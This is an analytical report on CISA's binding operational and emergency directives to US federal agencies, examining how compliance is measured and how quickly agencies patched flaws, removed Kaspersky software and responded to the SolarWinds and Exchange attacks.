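# CISA binding operational directives and how fast federal agencies complied

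## What a binding operational directive is and how compliance is measured

A binding operational directive (BOD) is a compulsory cybersecurity order from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to the civilian agencies of the federal government. One directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems that face the internet, and another required them to remove a Russian company's security software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, writes and oversees the directives. DHS issued the first, BOD 15-01, in May 2015. The first two digits of a directive's number usually give the federal fiscal year, which starts in October. In a bulletin of June 10, CISA (2026) announced BOD 26-04, which replaced the two directives that had set the main patching rules, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01.

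If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, which AI researchers call a takeoff, defenders might have only a short time to harden computers. Directives let one office order about a hundred organizations at once to do this, and more than a decade of experience shows how quickly those organizations act. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

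### Who may order what

Congress created the power to issue these directives in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), now sections 3552 to 3554 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* (2024). A directive must serve to protect federal information and systems from a "known or reasonably suspected information security threat, vulnerability, or risk", so DHS can act on a reasonable suspicion before an attack occurs. The law says directives may include rules for reporting security incidents, requirements for the contents of agencies' annual security reports, requirements to mitigate "exigent risks", and other operational requirements.

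The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets, sets security policy for the whole government. The Secretary of Homeland Security issues directives to carry out that policy, in consultation with OMB's director, who can revise or repeal any directive that departs from it. The secretary must also consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical security standards, about any directive that puts those standards into effect. The head of each agency is responsible for complying, but CISA cannot fine an agency that does not comply. If there is a substantial threat to an agency's security, the secretary may instead issue an emergency directive, a faster kind of order that Congress added in 2015.

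CISA was tracking compliance at 99 agencies when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published *Information Technology* (2020). The list ranged from the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs to small agencies such as the Marine Mammal Commission and the Barry M. Goldwater Scholarship Foundation. CISA left out the Executive Office of the President, although that office must also comply.

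Directives do not apply to national security systems, which the U.S. Code defines to include systems that involve intelligence work or the command of military forces or weapons, and systems that hold classified information. They also do not apply to systems of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies if a breach would have a "debilitating impact" on their mission. The exemption depends on the system, not the organization, so the Department of Justice, which is on CISA's list, need not apply a directive to its classified networks but must apply it to the rest. CISA's *BOD 23-01*, a directive of October 2022, extends the required actions to any unclassified system that another entity, such as a contractor, runs on an agency's behalf. Directives do not cover a company's own computers or those of states and cities.

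### From a topic to a closed directive

GAO's auditors worked on their review from October 2018 to February 2020. DHS had issued eight directives by then, and GAO examined the five that still had live requirements in December 2018:

- BOD 15-01, on critical flaws in internet-facing systems
- BOD 16-02, on threats to network devices
- BOD 17-01, on the removal of Kaspersky software
- BOD 18-01, on email and web security
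- BOD 18-02, on "high value assets", the systems that matter most to an agency's mission or to the government's security

GAO randomly selected 12 agencies for closer review from those that had spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2017. The 12 included the Treasury, NASA, the Tennessee Valley Authority and DHS itself. Because of the spending cutoff, the sample poorly represents the small agencies that make up most of CISA's list. GAO took its government-wide figures from DHS's own scanning data and reports.

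GAO described a process of five steps, which DHS first wrote down in October 2017 and still had in draft in January 2020.

1. **Identify.** CISA staff pick a topic after a trigger such as a technical assessment, an administration priority or a conversation with an outside body. They research the risk, the attackers and the possible fixes, write a business case, and sound out agencies' information officers.
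2. **Develop and approve.** Staff draft the directive and may rehearse it with one or more agencies in a tabletop exercise. The draft goes to OMB, NIST and DHS's lawyers for comment, and then to CISA's director for signature.
3. **Distribute.** CISA emails and telephones every affected agency within 24 hours of the signature. It may also send agencies a baseline that shows where each one stands.
4. **Implement and report.** Agencies file action plans. A CISA team tracks them, scans what it can and sends out scorecards. Each month CISA's managers see which agencies have complied, and decide whether to take a failure to the agency's senior officials. DHS officials counted 22 such escalations to a chief information officer or someone higher since BOD 15-01.
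5. **Close out.** DHS closes a directive when it has validated that every agency has finished, when the order has become unnecessary (because Congress has put it into law, for instance), or when it needs amending. Completion does not lift the requirement, and agencies must go on meeting it.

DHS did not follow its own steps closely. NIST officials told GAO that DHS often contacted them only one to two weeks before a directive was due out, and then did not always use their technical comments. The General Services Administration, which runs many of the contracts through which agencies buy technology, also complained that CISA had not coordinated with it on vendor issues before the email and web directive (BOD 18-01). CISA officials conceded that their approach had been ad hoc, but said that urgent threats sometimes force them to hurry. That is a fair defense of BOD 16-02, which responded to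 specific hacking tools, but a weaker one of BOD 18-01, because industry had already widely adopted the standards it imposed.

GAO recommended that DHS specify when it would consult each body, and closed the recommendation after DHS finalized a process in March 2020 that involved OMB and NIST from the start. Early consultation presumably takes time, but it is hard to tell how much because GAO gave no durations for the first two steps. Compliance figures start no earlier than the day a directive is issued, so they leave out those steps, which cover the weeks or months between noticing a danger and ordering a response.

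### Scans and self-reports

CISA can check some compliance itself by scanning the systems that agencies expose to the internet. These cyber hygiene scans use a commercial tool to look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and an in-house tool to test web and email settings. Each agency receives a weekly report of the results and, since June 2019, daily notices of new critical and high-severity flaws. Later scans show whether a flaw is still there, so CISA does not have to rely on agencies to confirm repairs.

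The scanners cannot examine the inside of an agency's network. Of the five directives GAO reviewed, CISA used scans to check compliance with two, BOD 15-01 (with its successor, BOD 19-02) and BOD 18-01. For BOD 16-02, BOD 17-01 and BOD 18-02, it relied on agencies' own reports. Many of the network devices in question were behind the agencies' firewalls, and some weaknesses were in security procedures that no scan could test. CISA officials said they had neither an automated way to detect such problems nor the staff to check for them manually. Under BOD 18-02, DHS assessors examined the high value assets and found the weaknesses, but agencies reported their own repairs.

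Jeanette Manfra, then CISA's assistant director for cybersecurity, told FCW in *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* that the agency had tried to stick "religiously" to measuring compliance independently, because on-site assessments had turned up many reasons to doubt what agencies reported. This was evidently hard to do, since three of the five directives relied on self-reports. Because compliance was not measured the same way for every directive, the figures for BOD 15-01 and BOD 16-02 are different kinds of evidence, even where both appear as percentages in the same audit.

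GAO recommended that CISA develop a strategy for checking selected agency reports, chosen by risk. FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* reported that DHS, in its reply, looked mainly to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a program in which monitoring tools inside agencies' networks feed a central dashboard. DHS expected that CDM, once fully deployed, would let it validate results much as the scans did, but some agencies had not yet finished the program's first two phases. GAO closed the recommendation in April 2021, when CISA added a risk-based approach to validation to its process.

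BOD 23-01 brought the larger change. By April 3, 2023, agencies had to run an automated search for all devices on their networks every 7 days and start scanning those devices for vulnerabilities every 14 days. They had to begin sending the results to their CDM dashboards within 72 hours, and CISA's analysts were to gain access to the detailed data. CISA can also request a search for a particular flaw. An agency must be able to start that search within 72 hours and must report whatever results it has within 7 days of the request.

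This is much better than a signed statement that the work is done. It still falls short of an outside check, because the agency runs the tools and any device its search misses will also be missing from CISA's data. The directive excludes short-lived systems, such as containers, and software that an outside company hosts and manages. Scans start every two weeks, so a flaw that appears just after one scan may not show up until the next.

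### Four ways to count

The most common measure of compliance is the share of items fixed by the deadline, where an item may be a vulnerability, a device or an internet domain. An item is fixed, or "remediated", when someone has removed the risk by patching, reconfiguring, disabling or disconnecting the system.

Two other measures describe how long repairs take. The median is the time by which half of the repairs were complete, and the mean is the ordinary average. Suppose an agency closes ten flaws in 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 245 days. The median is 6 days and the mean is 30. GAO preferred the median for BOD 15-01 because a few extreme values raised the average. The median is the right measure of a typical repair, but it can mislead about security. In this example, the flaw that stayed open for eight months barely affects the median, yet it gave attackers more time than the other nine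 combined. Both measures also omit flaws that are still open, since those have no closing time.

The strictest measure is the share of agencies that have done everything. It can give a startlingly different answer from the same data, as in this invented case of five agencies:

| Agency | Flaws found | Fixed by the deadline | Share fixed | All fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 192 | 96% | No |
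| B | 100 | 95 | 95% | No |
| C | 60 | 57 | 95% | No |
| D | 30 | 26 | 87% | No |
| E | 10 | 10 | 100% | Yes |
| **Total** | **400** | **380** | **95%** | **1 of 5 (20%)** |

The same results could truthfully be reported as 95 percent compliance or 20 percent, depending on the measure. Agency size accounts for much of the gap, because the strict test requires every host to comply, which is harder for agencies with more hosts. Among the 12 agencies GAO reviewed, one had 10 web hosts for CISA to scan and another had 2,848. If every host had a 99.9 percent chance of meeting the rules, independently of the others, the small agency would have a perfect score about 99 percent of the time and the large one about 6 percent. Real failures tend to cluster, because one bad template can affect hundreds of hosts, so large agencies' disadvantage is probably smaller. But a large agency that fails the strict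 test may be better run than a small one that passes. The strict test is still useful because an intruder may need only one vulnerable host.

Scores also depend on what counts as success. Under BOD 18-02, an agency that could not repair a serious weakness within 30 days could file a plan to repair it later. DHS's target of fixing 45 percent of such weaknesses within 30 days did not account for these plans, so an agency could follow the directive and still lower the score. GAO recommended that DHS align the target with the directive. GAO noted that DHS responded in July 2020 by separating configuration weaknesses, which staff can often correct quickly, from structural ones, which may take much longer. DHS then set a target of fixing 75 percent within 30 days for configuration weaknesses only. The old and new targets cannot be compared because they cover different sets of weaknesses.

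### When the clock starts

The time taken to fix a flaw also depends on when the count starts. In another invented case, a software company discloses a flaw and releases a patch on March 1. CISA adds the flaw to a catalog of urgent ones on March 11, a scan finds it on an agency's server on March 15, and the agency installs the patch on March 25. The repair took 24 days from disclosure, 14 from the catalog listing and 10 from detection. The agency would miss a two-week deadline counted from disclosure but meet one counted from either of the later dates. Attackers could have started exploiting the flaw on March 1, or earlier if they already knew of it.

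The directives have measured time from different starting points. Orders for a one-time job, such as removing Kaspersky software, count from the day DHS issued them. For BOD 15-01, GAO wrote in one place that the 30 days began when DHS notified the agency and in another that they began with the weekly scan report, while the performance data counted from first detection. These starting points probably differ by days at most, but the median repair times were short enough for days to matter. BOD 19-02 counted from initial detection, according to CISA's slides, *Binding Operational Directive 22-01* (2022). Under BOD 22-01, agencies worked to due dates that CISA set in its catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), a list of flaws that attackers have already used.

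When a deadline runs from the date of detection, agencies that scan rarely appear to fix flaws faster than they do, because the days before the scan are not counted. BOD 26-04 partly addresses this. According to *Three days to remediate*, a guide from the Linux vendor CIQ, the deadline runs from when CISA lists the flaw in the KEV catalog or when the agency finds it and updates its dashboard, whichever comes first. The deadline does not depend on when a patch is released, so an agency can reach it with nothing to install. Its remaining choices are then to reconfigure the system, switch it off or disconnect it.

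## Critical flaws on internet-facing systems: BOD 15-01 and BOD 19-02

Federal agencies had no fixed deadline for patching critical flaws until May 21, 2015, when *BOD 15-01* gave them 30 days to fix any critical flaw that DHS's scanners found on an internet-facing system. The 30 days ran from the weekly report that listed the flaw. The order covered future flaws as well as current ones. DHS had reason to act quickly because its sensors had detected attackers probing for known flaws such as Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed user names and passwords on unpatched servers, and many incident reports traced break-ins to outdated software or weak passwords.

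An agency that missed the deadline had to send DHS a written justification listing the obstacles, the planned steps and a target date for the fix. It then had to send monthly updates until the flaw was gone. DHS passed the scan results to OMB every quarter.

### A severity score as the trigger

BOD 15-01 took its definition of "critical" from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates flaws on a ten-point scale. Only flaws with a score of ten counted. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how badly that would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 2 of the standard, which was current in May 2015, the formula for any flaw with some impact was:

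base score = 1.176 × (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5)

Impact and exploitability each have a maximum of about 10. A flaw reaches both maximums only if an attacker can exploit it over a network, without logging in or needing special conditions, and can then compromise the system completely. Its score is 1.176 × 8.5, which rounds to 10.0. If the attack also depends on a moderately unusual condition, exploitability drops to 8.6 and the score to 9.3. BOD 15-01 set no deadline for such a flaw, even though it could still give an attacker full control of the system.

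The base score describes only the flaw, so a flaw gets the same score, and the same deadline, on a payroll server as on a forgotten test page. *BOD 19-02*, which replaced BOD 15-01 in April 2019, explains that CISA cannot know each network's circumstances and leaves agencies to decide what to fix first within the time limits. The base score also doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CISA later conceded that the score alone was "insufficient to drive prioritization" and recommended that agencies look first at the KEV catalog.

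### Four years of repairs

GAO's 2020 audit published DHS's scanning figures for the four years of BOD 15-01. Each year runs from May 21 to May 20.

| Critical flaws, all agencies | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed within 30 days of detection | 58% | 87% | 85% | 61% |
| Median time to close | 16 days | 6 days | 6 days | 11 days |
| Mean time to close | 53 days | 18 days | 13 days | 34 days |

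Over the whole period, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws within 30 days, or 69 percent. The simple average of the four yearly shares is 73 percent, so the years with lower shares must have had somewhat more flaws than the others. These figures start the 30 days at detection rather than at the weekly report, so they slightly understate how often agencies complied.

For a government this size, 3,600 flaws is a small number, about nine per agency per year. In 2017–18, four of the 12 agencies that GAO studied closely had none. With about 900 flaws a year, 45 more late repairs lower the government-wide score by five percentage points. One badly run network could cause that many, so small changes in the table mean little.

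The improvement after the first year is too large to dismiss this way. The 12 agencies improved similarly, from about 61 percent on time to about 90 percent, and one of them cut its average repair time from about 60 days to 17. But some of the change may reflect a backlog. If scans had found a flaw months before the directive and agencies closed it in the summer of 2015, its long life would raise the first year's mean but be weak evidence of how quickly agencies handled new flaws.

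GAO's table starts on the day DHS issued BOD 15-01, so it has no earlier data for comparison. When CISA (2019) announced BOD 19-02, it credited its work with agencies for "a substantial decrease in vulnerabilities over time", but gave no averages for the periods before or after BOD 15-01. GAO's figures support a similar claim for the middle two years, when the share of late repairs fell from 42 percent to about 14 percent. But by the announcement on April 29, 2019, the fourth year was nearly over and the late share had risen back to 39 percent.

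### The long tail

A median of 6 days is fast, but it doesn't show how long agencies took to close the slower half of the flaws. If agencies had closed flaws at a constant rate, halving the number still open every 6 days, 1/32 would have remained after 30 days and 97 percent would have met the deadline. In 2016–17, 87 percent did, which left 13 percent still open at day 30, about four times the share that a constant rate implies.

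The same comparison works for the mean. With a constant rate, the mean is the median divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.44 times the median.

| Year | Median | On time if rate constant | On time, measured | Mean if rate constant | Mean, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 16 days | 73% | 58% | 23 days | 53 days |
| 2016–17 | 6 days | 97% | 87% | 9 days | 18 days |
| 2017–18 | 6 days | 97% | 85% | 9 days | 13 days |
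| 2018–19 | 11 days | 85% | 61% | 16 days | 34 days |

Every year, fewer flaws met the deadline than a constant closure rate would predict, and the mean time to close was higher. Part of the gap may arise because the median and mean omit flaws that are still open, while the share that met the deadline may count them. But the pattern is too consistent for that to be the whole explanation, and some flaws were much harder to close than others.

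A model that splits flaws into two groups reproduces the 2016–17 figures: a median of 6 days to fix a flaw, a mean of 18 days, and 87 percent fixed on time. In the first group, which has 82 percent of the flaws, half of those still open are fixed every 4.6 days. In the second, which has the other 18 percent, half are fixed every 48 days. The model is only an illustration, because three adjustable numbers can usually match three measurements. If it is roughly right, about 8 percent of all flaws were still open after 60 days and 5 percent after 90.

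Between 2016–17 and 2017–18, the mean repair time fell from 18 days to 13, although the median stayed at 6 days and the share of repairs made on time slipped by two percentage points. If on-time repairs averaged 8 days in both years, late repairs must have averaged about 85 days in the earlier year and 41 in the later one. Agencies were missing the deadline about as often but by much less. This matters for security because, on the same assumption, late repairs accounted for about 60 percent of all the days on which a critical flaw was open to attack in 2016–17.

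The flaws that stay open longest can have mundane explanations. DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2020), a quarterly progress report, describes three open flaws at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, all in cameras that were collecting video evidence for an active investigation. Patching a camera meant switching it off, which might have jeopardized the case, so the agency left the flaws unpatched. They were still open at the end of March 2020, and the repair was tentatively scheduled for August. A 30-day rule would not have changed that decision, although the agency could presumably have put the cameras behind a firewall in the meantime.

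### How much the shutdown explains

DHS attributed the fall in 2018–19 to the partial government shutdown that began on December 22, 2018, and lasted 35 days. Agencies without funding furloughed many of the staff who would have made the repairs, and several told CISA so, according to DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2019). The shutdown slowed some repairs, but it is less clear that it explains the whole fall.

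The shutdown could have caused agencies to miss the 30-day limit only for flaws that scans found during its 35 days or in the 30 days before it, a total of 65 days, or 18 percent of the year. In the worst case, agencies fixed none of these flaws on time. If flaws appeared evenly through the year and agencies fixed 85 percent of the others on time, as they had the year before, the yearly figure would then have been 70 percent. The actual figure was 61 percent. In the same worst case, the median would have risen from 6 days to about 8, but it rose to 11.

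The worst case is also far too pessimistic. Many agencies had funding and stayed open, and at the previous year's pace, agencies would have fixed most flaws found in late November before the shutdown began. A backlog could explain the difference, but only if on-time repairs had stayed at zero for more than five weeks after the reopening. Flaws could also have been concentrated in the winter months, but DHS published no monthly figures to confirm this.

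A second set of DHS figures suggests that the decline began before the shutdown. For a departmental performance goal, DHS tracked the combined share of critical flaws fixed within 15 days and high-severity flaws fixed within 30. That share was 52 percent in fiscal year 2018. It was 32 percent in October to December 2018, although the shutdown covered only the last ten days of the quarter. By the end of March 2019 it had risen to 38 percent, even though most of the shutdown fell between January and March.

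DHS attributed the low scores to the furloughs and to a goal that was stricter than the directive, since BOD 15-01 allowed 30 days for critical flaws and set no limit for high-severity ones. That mismatch presumably existed in fiscal 2018 too, so it explains why scores were low but not why they fell by 20 points. Some flaws found in December came due during the shutdown, which would explain part of the autumn figure. Most likely, repairs had already slowed before December 22 for a reason DHS did not report, and the shutdown then slowed them further.

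### Fifteen days: BOD 19-02

On April 29, 2019, DHS brought the rule into line with its goal by issuing BOD 19-02, which stayed in force until June 2026. It required agencies to fix critical flaws within 15 days and high-severity flaws within 30, counted from first detection instead of from the weekly report. A flaw detected just after one report went out might go unreported for almost a week, so an agency could have had up to 37 days from detection to fix a critical flaw under the old rule. BOD 19-02 cut that to 15 days, nearly half of which could pass before the weekly report arrived. The daily notices that CISA introduced in June 2019 removed most of that delay.

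For critical flaws, the change was smaller than it looks, because the two-group model above implies that agencies were already fixing about 77 percent of them within 15 days in 2016–17. The bigger change was a deadline for high-severity flaws, which no directive had covered before. DHS's combined measure for fiscal 2018 was only 52 percent, while GAO found that 85 percent of critical flaws were fixed within 30 days, over a year that overlapped with fiscal 2018 by more than seven months. Some of that difference arises because DHS's measure allowed half as long to fix critical flaws, but slow repair of high-severity flaws probably explains more of it.

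CISA also began sending each agency a partly completed remediation plan that listed every overdue flaw, instead of waiting for the agency to write a justification. The agency had three working days to add what was delaying the repairs, how it was reducing the risk in the meantime, and when it expected to finish. CISA defended the short turnaround by saying that an agency should have started planning well before the repair deadline passed.

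Pressure on an agency that still did nothing built up slowly. DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2021) sets out the schedule:

1. A day or two after the deadline, CISA emails or calls its usual contact at the agency.
2. Five business days later, it contacts the same person again.
3. After another five business days, it goes to the chief information security officer.
4. After ten more, it goes to the chief information officer.
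5. After a further ten, it goes to the senior official responsible for the agency's risk management.

The last of these steps comes about six weeks after the missed deadline. For a critical flaw, that is two months after detection, four times the period allowed for repair. DHS reported that escalations helped close findings faster but gave no numbers.

CISA's scans also limited what anyone could measure. They covered only fixed public addresses in the older IPv4 format, not hostnames, changing addresses or the newer IPv6 format. Agencies had five working days to tell CISA about any change in their addresses. If an agency failed to report a new server, CISA would not scan it, and any flaw on it would not affect the agency's score. Agencies could dispute a finding as a false alarm, and if CISA accepted the evidence, it left the finding out of the main report for a year.

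### Results after April 2019

DHS kept publishing its combined measure. From BOD 19-02 onward, the measure and the directive used the same time limits, so the measure is the closest thing to a compliance record for the directive.

| Fiscal year (from October) | Critical and high-severity flaws fixed on time | DHS's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 52% | 80% |
| 2019 | 59% | 70% |
| 2020 | 75% | 70% |

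DHS had originally aimed for 90 percent by September 2019 but later lowered the target, according to its *2018-2019 Agency Priority Goals*. Agencies missed the lower target that year, then beat it in 2020.

The reported figure rose during fiscal 2019 from 32 percent in December to 38 in March, 50 in June and 59 in September, according to the quarterly editions of DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2019). These appear to be running totals for the year, as the 2020 figures explicitly are. If each quarter had about the same number of flaws, agencies fixed 44 percent on time in January to March, 74 percent in April to June and 86 percent in July to September. So most of the improvement came after DHS issued the directive at the end of April, and DHS reported a substantial increase in compliance. The shutdown's backlog also ended and the daily notices began in those months, so the timing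 alone cannot show which of the three caused the improvement.

The running share of flaws fixed on time was 70 percent in March 2020, rose to 77 percent in June, according to DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2020), and ended the year at 75 percent. For the last quarter, DHS gave counts, which it rarely did. Agencies fixed 343 of 488 flaws on time, or 70 percent. That was probably worse than in the same quarter a year earlier, even though the rule had by then been in effect for well over a year.

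These figures don't continue GAO's table, because GAO counted critical flaws fixed within 30 days, while DHS combined critical flaws fixed within 15 days with high-severity flaws fixed within 30. DHS's progress reports also give no median or mean repair time, so they don't show whether the slowest repairs got faster under BOD 19-02. An agency could have raised its score by fixing critical flaws on day 14 instead of day 20 while leaving its oldest flaws unfixed.

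There appears to be no comparable government-wide series for the period from October 2020 to the directive's revocation in June 2026. The White House's *FISMA FY 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2022) lists among its main findings that agencies showed "improvements in cyber hygiene" but that more work was necessary, and it gives no percentage. A series covering the whole period would also have a break on June 13, 2022, when CISA began using the latest available version of CVSS for each flaw. CISA treats a version 2 score as critical only if it is exactly 10.0, while in version 3 "critical" covers every score from 9.0 to 10.0. More flaws could therefore fall under the 15-day limit even if the software and the agencies' work stayed the same.

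The DHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, reviewed DHS's own security in fiscal 2021 and found that the department had been late in patching critical and high-risk flaws on selected workstations and network equipment (DHS OIG, 2022). Most such machines sit inside the network, where BOD 19-02 does not apply, so the finding does not measure compliance with that directive. It does cast doubt on what agencies report about systems that CISA cannot scan. Using its monthly security scorecards, DHS had reported that 79 percent of affected devices were patched within 30 days in fiscal 2019, and in 2020 it described itself as "the model agency" for responding to directives. The inspector general found inaccurate figures in the monthly scorecards for 2021.

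## Orders against a single urgent threat: network devices, Kaspersky software and emergency directives

BOD 15-01 and BOD 19-02 were standing rules for whatever flaws the scanners found. DHS has also issued orders against particular threats, which give every agency one job. Response times have varied far more under these orders. Agencies took a compromised network-monitoring program offline within three days in December 2020, but they needed about two years to secure their firewalls and routers after a September 2016 order.

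### Firewalls and routers: BOD 16-02

On August 30, 2016, DHS's cybersecurity operations center published a report on threats to network devices, the firewalls and routers that filter and carry an organization's traffic. On September 27, DHS issued BOD 16-02, which required federal agencies to apply the report's fixes. The fixes covered hacking tools aimed at firewalls, Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (a firewall), and possible tampering with ROM Monitor, the program that starts many Cisco devices.

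Agencies had 45 days to make every fix and report that they had finished. Those that had not finished had to report by the same deadline what was stopping them and how they were limiting the risk in the meantime, and then update DHS every 30 days.

Within six months, agencies had patched about half of the affected devices or upgraded their outdated software, according to GAO. In October 2018, 25 months after the order, they reported that the last devices were done. By then they had secured more than 11,000. If that was roughly the total, they fixed the first half at about 900 a month and the second half at fewer than 300 a month.

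Half of the network devices took roughly 30 times as long to fix as the 6-day median for critical flaws on internet-facing systems in 2016–17. The real gap may be wider, because agencies reported their own progress under BOD 16-02, and unchecked reports are more likely to overstate an agency's speed than to understate it.

Five of GAO's 12 sampled agencies reported finishing by the deadline. Another five filed the required plans and finished between April 2017 and October 2018. The remaining two could not show GAO that they had finished. DHS nevertheless reported that every agency had done the work by October 2018, and the secretary approved a memorandum of completion in March 2019. GAO did not reconcile the two accounts. The two agencies may have done the work but kept poor records, or DHS may have accepted incorrect reports.

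CISA officials blamed the delay on the large number of "end-of-life" devices to replace, the need to replace mission-critical devices, and the work of changing default settings. The manufacturer of an end-of-life device no longer supports it, so there may be no patch to install. To replace it, the agency has to find the money, order a new device, wait for delivery, and move its traffic across at a time when it can tolerate an outage. Doing all that in 45 days would be hard for one important firewall, let alone for hundreds. Agencies could rarely switch the old devices off instead, because a network cannot run without its routers and loses much of its protection without its firewalls.

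The order evidently came without enough funding. In March 2019, DHS suggested that OMB give agencies supplemental funds to carry out current and future directives, and OMB contacted agencies that had listed budget as an obstacle. By then, agencies had reported BOD 16-02 complete.

### Kaspersky software: BOD 17-01

BOD 17-01 took much less time. On September 13, 2017, DHS ordered agencies to remove all security products branded as Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. DHS was concerned about ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and about Russian laws that could compel the company to help intercept communications. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, so a hostile government that controlled it could do serious damage.

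Agencies had 30 days to find out whether they had any Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan the removal and 90 days to start it. By April 2018, about seven months after the order, officials at every agency had attested that the products were gone or had never been there. DHS declared the directive complete in July.

GAO's sample suggests that most agencies had little to do. Ten of the 12 agencies found no Kaspersky products. One found some and removed them before the 60-day planning deadline. The last finished removing them on December 6, 2017, 84 days after the order and a week before the deadline to start removal. For most of the sample, BOD 17-01 was in effect an order to search, so the results are little evidence of how quickly a large agency can remove a product it uses widely.

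The two agencies that did have Kaspersky products faced a different kind of work from that required by BOD 16-02. An agency can uninstall antivirus software and replace it with another product without buying hardware. The steps are much the same on each computer, so administrators can often do them remotely on many machines at once.

BOD 17-01 was the only one of the five directives in GAO's review for which GAO did not find agencies missing deadlines. The order set a date for starting the removal but none for finishing it, which helps explain this result. An agency that began on day 90 and took another year would have met every deadline.

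The order also did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which agencies would have found much harder to trace. On December 12, 2017, the day before agencies had to begin removal, Congress put the ban into law and extended it to products and services that Kaspersky developed or provided.

### Emergency directives

CISA can issue an emergency directive for threats that cannot wait 45 days. CISA's *ED 21-02* (2021) explains that the law lets it order "any lawful action" in the operation of an agency's systems, including those run by a contractor for the agency. Congress has delegated the decision to issue such an order to CISA's director. By November 2019, CISA had issued only one emergency directive, ED 19-01, on tampering with the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as *dhs.gov* into numerical addresses.

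Later orders often set one deadline for a quick fix and a later one for a fuller fix. CISA's *Emergency Directive 20-03* (2020), on a flaw in Windows servers that handle DNS, is the clearest example. It gave agencies about a day to install Microsoft's patch or apply a workaround in the Windows registry, and another week to install the patch everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *CISA Emergency Directive Requires Immediate Mitigation of Log4j Vulnerabilities* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, is the source for the deadlines on Log4j, a widely used logging tool.

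| Emergency directive | First step and time allowed | Later step and time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ED 20-03, Windows DNS servers (July 2020) | Patch or apply the workaround: about 1 day | Patch all Windows servers: 8 days |
| ED 21-02, Microsoft Exchange (March 2021) | Patch or disconnect, then report: 2 days | Harden the servers: 117 days |
| ED 22-02, Log4j (December 2021) | Update, reduce the risk or remove: 6 days | Report affected applications: 11 days |

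All times are counted from the original order. CISA added the Exchange hardening requirements four weeks after that order, so agencies actually had 89 days to meet them.

The deadlines in these orders do not show how quickly agencies complied. The orders on Exchange and Log4j required CISA to report agencies' progress to the Secretary of Homeland Security and OMB, but not to the public. Most of what is publicly known about compliance comes from officials' testimony and remarks, which are usually less exact than GAO's tables.

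### SolarWinds: three days to disconnect

Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program that organizations use to manage their networks. Nearly 18,000 organizations received the updates. Prompt patching was no defense, because the attackers got in through the official updates. On December 13, 2020, CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01, which ordered agencies to disconnect the affected versions or switch them off.

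Wales (2021), then CISA's acting director, testified to the Senate in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* that every agency that had reported using an affected version had taken it offline within 72 hours. This leaves out any agency that did not know it had the software. Wales did not say how many agencies reported using it, although in *Prevention, Response, and Recovery* (2021) he put the total number of federal civilian agencies at 102. Even so, no other order discussed here has a published completion rate as high.

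Agencies disconnected Orion quickly because they did not have to buy or test anything or wait for a patch. They could also manage without it for a while, since their networks kept running even though administrators had lost a tool for monitoring them. Switching off a main firewall or a payroll system would have been a much harder choice.

Taking Orion offline did not remove intruders who had already moved to other systems. In many cases they had used their access to an organization's own network to reach its email in Microsoft's cloud. The campaign had begun by September 2019, 15 months before the order, and CISA confirmed that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies. CISA began to release guidance on evicting them only in March 2021. On March 18, 95 days after the order, Wales told senators that rebuilding secure networks was "just beginning".

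The government cut off the attackers' original route in three days, but the cleanup took more than six months. Several agencies still had required actions to complete in June 2021, according to a GAO report quoted by House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). CISA was still helping agencies where the attackers had gone beyond the initial break-in. Six agencies told GAO that they had been unable to keep enough data on network activity to work out what had happened. Without those records, an agency can't be confident that it has found every stolen account or hidden way back in.

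### Exchange: patching is not eviction

CISA faced the same problem in March 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software that many organizations use to run their own email servers. The White House attributed the attacks to hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). CISA issued ED 21-02 on March 3, requiring a report from every agency by noon on March 5.

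The instructions depended on whether an agency had forensic expertise. Agencies that did first had to copy their servers' memory and logs and look for signs of a break-in. If they found none, they had to patch immediately. Otherwise, they had to disconnect the server and keep it off the agency's network until CISA told them to rebuild. Agencies without the expertise had to disconnect their servers straight away. This was a sensible way to handle a shortage of specialists, since disconnecting a server takes little skill, but it meant that the least prepared agencies would lose their email servers even if nobody had attacked them.

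A week after the order, Eric Goldstein, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, told a House subcommittee that agencies had dealt with the "vast majority" of their Exchange servers. Nextgov's *CISA* (2021) reported no confirmed compromises at civilian agencies at that point, but Goldstein cautioned that CISA was still checking agencies' analyses. "Vast majority" could mean 80 percent or 99 percent, and the difference matters because one server can give an attacker a way into a whole network.

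Patching a vulnerability does not remove an intruder who is already inside. In CyberScoop's *Thousands of Exchange servers breached prior to patching, CISA boss says*, Wales, speaking about all organizations and not just federal ones, warned that thousands of servers had been patched but were still compromised, and that their owners believed they were safe.

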